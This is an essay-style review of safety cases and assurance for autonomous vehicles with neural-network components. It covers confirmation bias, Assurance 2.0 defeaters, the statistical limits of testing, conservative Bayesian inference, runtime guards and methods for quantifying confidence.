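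Confirmation bias can also affect careful work on a small scale. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. The SMIRK team concluded that its braking system met every requirement, although in its own results the system missed the construction worker in about 9% of images. Outsiders can't tell whether confirmation bias was the reason, but a team trying to prove the system unsafe would probably have started with that figure.

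One reply is that someone else should challenge the case. Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating North Sea oil and gas, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Britain and Australia rely on rigorous challenge by a strong regulator for this reason. Leveson doubts that most countries can afford it. By her count, Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also asks how a regulator could be an expert on every kind of argument a company might choose.

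Prescriptive regulation needs human judgement too. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in the same *NYTimes* discussion (2014) why the people who certify civil aircraft would not suffer from the bias just as badly. Rules leave less room for that bias. After the Hartley disaster, a mine owner could not argue that one shaft was enough. But rules like that come from long experience with similar machines, and there is no comparable experience with deep learning. A regulator would not know how to prescribe a safe way to train a pedestrian detector. Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an unchallenged safety case, but her alternative isn't yet available for learned components.

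### Searching for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to build the challenge into the case itself. Their method, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires developers to search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and to record what they found and how they dealt with it. The record becomes part of the case, as a hazard log already is. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that give reasons to think a claim is false (rebutting) from those that only weaken the support for it (undercutting). For the claim that a detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000, the record might include these:

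| Defeater | Kind | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| In road trials, the detector repeatedly missed people on crutches | Rebutting | Retrain it and test it again |
| The test and training images show the same streets | Undercutting | Test it on new streets |
| The annotators may have overlooked the same people as the network | Undercutting | Audit a random sample of labels |

Because of the second defeater, the test no longer gives much reason to believe the claim about the detector, though the claim could still be true.

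Developers have to refute each defeater with further argument or evidence, change the system so that the defeater no longer matters, or accept it as a residual doubt. They can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares this approach with eliminative argumentation, which supports a claim by removing the reasons to doubt it.

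Assurance 2.0 also makes developers ask how likely their evidence would be if the claim were false. Let a be the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and b its probability if a stated counterclaim is true. One common measure of how strongly the evidence favours the claim is

(a − b) / (a + b),

which is 0 if the evidence is equally likely either way and approaches 1 as b becomes tiny compared with a. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000, and the counterclaim is that it misses 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 encounters without a miss has a 99% chance of happening under the claim and a 90% chance under the counterclaim, so the measure is only about 0.05. For 30,000 encounters without a miss, the chances are 74% and 5%, and the measure is 0.87. An engineer who wants the system to pass might be pleased with either result, but the calculation shows that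 the first is nearly worthless.

This works well against bias in how people read evidence, but less well against bias in what they look for, since a team can record fifty trivial defeaters and overlook the one that matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, points out two further places where the method depends on judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how high a confirmation measure has to be, and they let developers ignore residual doubts they consider minor when weighing the evidence. People who want to launch the product should therefore not decide which doubts are minor.

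### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is surprisingly little evidence on this. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at York and have good reason to want a better answer, call the evidence base poor. They consider reports from big projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes. The main review of whether assurance cases are effective, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners. It collected seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, such as that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, but did not measure whether they reduce accidents.

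A 2003 review of the British regime by the consultancy Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, found "good support" for the idea that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, nobody had thought about the operation in such a structured way before writing the safety case. Views on whether it improved safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, so it is better evidence that safety cases change how engineers work than that they save lives.

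Comparisons between industries don't settle whether safety cases improve safety. Leveson points out that civil aviation and the American navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without them. Wilkinson replies that one navy with a few classes of submarine can write detailed rules, whereas many companies run offshore installations that are nearly all different. Wilkinson also found no source for Leveson's statement that offshore oil production had much higher accident rates under safety cases. But the British figures Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they can't show that safety improved after its introduction.

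Even with perfect records, it would take a very long time to find out whether safety cases prevent major accidents. Suppose they prevent 30% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 150 major accidents without safety cases and 105 with them, over equal periods. In an industry with one major accident every five years, each period would last about 750 years.

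Smaller questions are easier to study. In the email debate, Andrew Rae of York suggested experiments on which errors reviewers are good at finding, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much they change their judgement if somebody first tells them the system is probably safe. Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare rival theories of how safety cases work, including theories that safety cases do harm.

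The best defence of safety cases is that almost no safety activity has better evidence behind it, so the useful question is whether they do more good than spending the same money on something else. That is a fair reason to keep using safety cases provisionally, but not to trust them. Rae sees no reason why a well-made safety case should be worse than prescriptive rules, but is not convinced that any industry consistently makes them well, except possibly the railways. Rae adds that if a car is safe only below 40 mph and everybody drives it at 50, at some point one has to stop calling it safe.

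### Testing cannot reach the lowest failure rates

The most dangerous failures of an airliner's systems are supposed to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that a billion hours is about 115,000 years. Butler and Finelli made the same argument about flight software in the early 1990s. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the testing time to about 11 years, but any change to the software would mean restarting the tests.

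Cars have a less demanding target, but it is still out of reach before launch. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to driverless cars in 2016. At the rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do better takes this distance without a death:

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

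A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Waymo's fleet has driven far more than 100 cars could, but it did so after launch and on many versions of the software.

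Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. Suppose a system has run for t hours without a failure, and nobody knew anything about its failure rate beforehand, so that all rates seemed equally likely. The probability that it runs for another s hours without a failure is then

t / (t + s).

When s = t, this is one half, so after a year without an accident, a company that relied only on its operating record could claim at most a 50% chance of a second accident-free year.

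### What prior evidence can add

Hazard analysis, design reviews, proofs and component tests all give some reason for confidence before a car or aircraft enters service, and Bayesian statistics can combine that confidence with the operating record. The calculation usually requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two claims that the engineers can defend, and it assumes the worst about everything else.

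In the simplest version, they state only a probability p that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with an unknown probability q on each trip. After n trips without a failure, the probability of another n without a failure is

[p + (1 − p)y²] / [p + (1 − p)y], where y = (1 − q)ⁿ.

Nobody knows q, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest result. If q is large, the system would almost certainly have failed already, and if q is tiny, it will probably go on working. The worst value lies in between, which reduces the formula to 2√p / (1 + √p).

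| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Lowest probability of doubling the record without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

With moderate prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's even odds improve to a level a regulator might accept. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a developer could build on this by bootstrapping, using limited early operation as the evidence for wider use. Waymo's mileage limits on new releases could serve the same purpose. On SRI's *assurance cases* page, Rushby calls a result by Povyakalo, Strigini and Bishop "the best explanation we have for how assurance actually works".

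For deep learning, the trouble is p. Engineers might be 90% sure that a short program for checking speeds has no dangerous fault. They can't say that about a pedestrian detector, because every such detector misses some pedestrians. They could instead state a probability θ that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, a car that meets this goal only just meets it, and one that doesn't is only just worse than a human driver. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then at least

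θ / (1 − θ) × e^(0.9 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes the following distances:

| Prior confidence θ | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

A well-supported θ of 90% cuts Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by almost three-quarters. A sceptic who starts at 50% needs slightly more than the full distance, because the calculation uses conservative assumptions about everything left unspecified. The first row shows the risk of this method, since a company that claims 95% from the start needs no driving at all. Conservative Bayesian inference still needs the safety case, because the conclusion depends on how much confidence the case deserved before the car went on the road, and an over-optimistic θ would bring the bias back.

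### Guarding the network or grading the confidence

A learned component makes it harder to build the deductive argument that Rushby would like, because nobody can fully specify the component or explain exactly how it works. Lee and colleagues describe how safety arguments for AI rely less on deduction and more on induction and statistics. For example, someone might argue that because a network did well on one set of images, it will probably do well on similar ones. Critics say that "probably" is not good enough, because the next image may differ from the earlier ones in a way nobody noticed.

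Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, largely agree with the critics. They argue that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works and how it fails. Since nobody knows this about a neural network, they say developers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check its output with a guard, such as a runtime monitor made of conventional software. The safety argument then rests mainly on the guard.

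The mathematics of this design is better than for two networks. Engineers can't simply multiply two networks' failure rates, because both tend to fail in the same hard cases. But Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that a different multiplication is legitimate if the guard is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. For a random encounter,

P(both fail) ≤ P(network fails) × P(guard has a fault).

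Once engineers have built the guard, it either has a fault or doesn't, no matter how hard an encounter is, so hard encounters can't correlate the two terms. If the network fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the engineers are justifiably 99% sure that the guard is fault-free, the bound is 1 in 100,000, which is the braking car's limit. Supporting that bound takes only a few thousand test encounters for the network and a very strong argument that the guard, a small piece of software, is fault-free.

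A guard can be fault-free in this sense only if it works without machine learning. For an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, an independent satellite position could show that it is drifting towards the edge. But for pedestrian detection, a guard that stopped the car for every radar echo would also stop it for drain covers, and a guard that could distinguish a child from a drain cover would need its own neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for perception may itself have to use AI that differs from the main system. The probability that such a guard has no faults is close to zero, so the formula no longer helps, and both networks may miss the same child.

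Other researchers accept that the step is inductive and try to measure how strong it is. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, define assurance as a matter of degree. They measure it as the probability that the whole system has a stated property, such as staying on the runway, and they calculated this for an autonomous aviation system. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) applies the same idea to components, where the property might be the accuracy of a sensor. The system can use the measure while running. For example, if the probability of staying on the runway fell from 99.99% to 99%, the aircraft could slow down before breaking any limit.

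On this view, asking for certainty about a network is a mistake, because regulators already accept graded evidence about metal fatigue and human pilots. The comparison is only partly fair. Engineers have physical theories of how cracks grow, and pilots have a century of accident records, but a probability estimate for a network holds only in conditions like those of its data. The estimate is also likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, where it is most needed.

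The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. AMLAS lets developers set a less demanding requirement for a network when other parts of the system can catch its mistakes, so one assurance case can include both a guard and a graded claim. Developers have little excuse for not using a simple, independent check when one exists. For pedestrian detection, which has no such check, they can offer only graded confidence, limited by the test data and prior evidence.

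### End-to-end driving models

Some newer cars use one large network that turns camera images directly into a planned path or a steering command. This makes AMLAS harder to apply, because the method places a measurable requirement on one component. An end-to-end model has no separate detector that must find pedestrians within 50 metres, so the developers have to argue that the driving as a whole is safe, much as they do for a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

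Zheng and colleagues object to making a large model the trusted core of a vehicle. They argue that testing the model's accuracy or the variety of its inputs provides little evidence that the system is safe, and that scale and missing specifications make formal proofs about large models difficult. They want large models to help build an explicit description of the scene, such as a scene graph, and other software to make the decisions. When the model reports a pedestrian, it should also report its uncertainty and the conditions in which the report is reliable, and it should be able to answer "unknown". Engineers could then test the description and check it against rules.

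This would restore a place for requirements and monitors, but it would not remove the inductive step. Zheng and colleagues concede that errors in perception carry over into the description, and that the link between what a sensor records and a concept such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete on an open road. Supporters of end-to-end driving can argue that a fixed list of objects discards information the network could have used. Comparing the two designs on the same roads would test that claim, but even if the end-to-end car performed better on average, it would be harder to make a safety case for it. Its makers can still add a conventional check that rejects a planned path if, for example, it crosses a solid barrier on the map.

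*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests keeping the top claim narrow. The claim should name the model version, the vehicle or robot it controls, the tasks, the conditions and how much authority the system has. The case should also state which changes would require a new assessment. A claim that version 12 is safe on dry motorways is much easier to test, and therefore to defend, than a claim that a company's driving model is safe.

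### Can confidence in an argument be a number?

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate a confidence figure for a safety case, such as "97% confidence that the car is acceptably safe", usually by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers up the argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The inventors had mostly shown that their method gave a plausible answer for one example, without testing it in experiments or against past systems. Graydon and Holloway changed the inventors' own examples and, according to Rushby (2017), showed that all twelve methods can give implausible answers.

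Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, with 99% confidence that each of the first nine is under control and no confidence for the tenth, which is failing to brake for pedestrians. The average confidence is 89%, which sounds respectable, but the car should not be allowed on the road. Rushby's explanation is that the methods treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic that connects it. If the top claim needs all ten subclaims, strong support for nine can't make up for the lack of support for the tenth.

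Multiplying the confidence in each subclaim gives the confidence in the whole case only if the doubts are independent. If a case needs 100 subclaims and each has 99% confidence, multiplication gives 37%. But if all the doubts come from one shared assumption, confidence in the case is 99%. In the worst case, where no two subclaims are ever wrong together, it is 0%.

Herd and Heinemann's method for their cone detector has a different flaw. It treats the detection rate in testing, 0.956, as the degree of belief in the claim about the detector's performance. If the safety requirement were to find 99% of cones, the formula would still give a belief of 0.956, even though the test would have shown almost conclusively that the network fails the requirement. The network missed 106 cones, and one that just met the requirement would have missed about 24. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty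 because they don't know how good the data are, and they choose the amount by judgement.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the most developed reply. Its new method uses elementary probability, but the rule for combining subclaims depends on how the argument divides the parent claim and on how far the subclaims depend on each other. This addresses the example of the hundred subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply probabilities only to arguments that have already passed a logical check, so a case with an unsupported hazard would get no score. Somebody still has to judge how dependent the subclaims are, and nobody has yet tested the method with the kind of experiment or historical comparison that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

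Their other advice is to put probabilities inside the claims wherever possible. "The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000" is something that a test can support or refute, while "we are 95% sure of this argument" is a report of somebody's state of mind. The second kind of number is still useful for seeing which doubts matter most. Suppose the makers of the braking car are 95% sure that their argument is right and the failure rate is 10⁻⁵, but think that if the argument is wrong the rate could be 10⁻³. The average rate they should expect is

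0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵,

six times the limit. More than four-fifths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so another year of testing under the same assumptions would hardly reduce it. The makers would do better to spend the year looking for the mistake.
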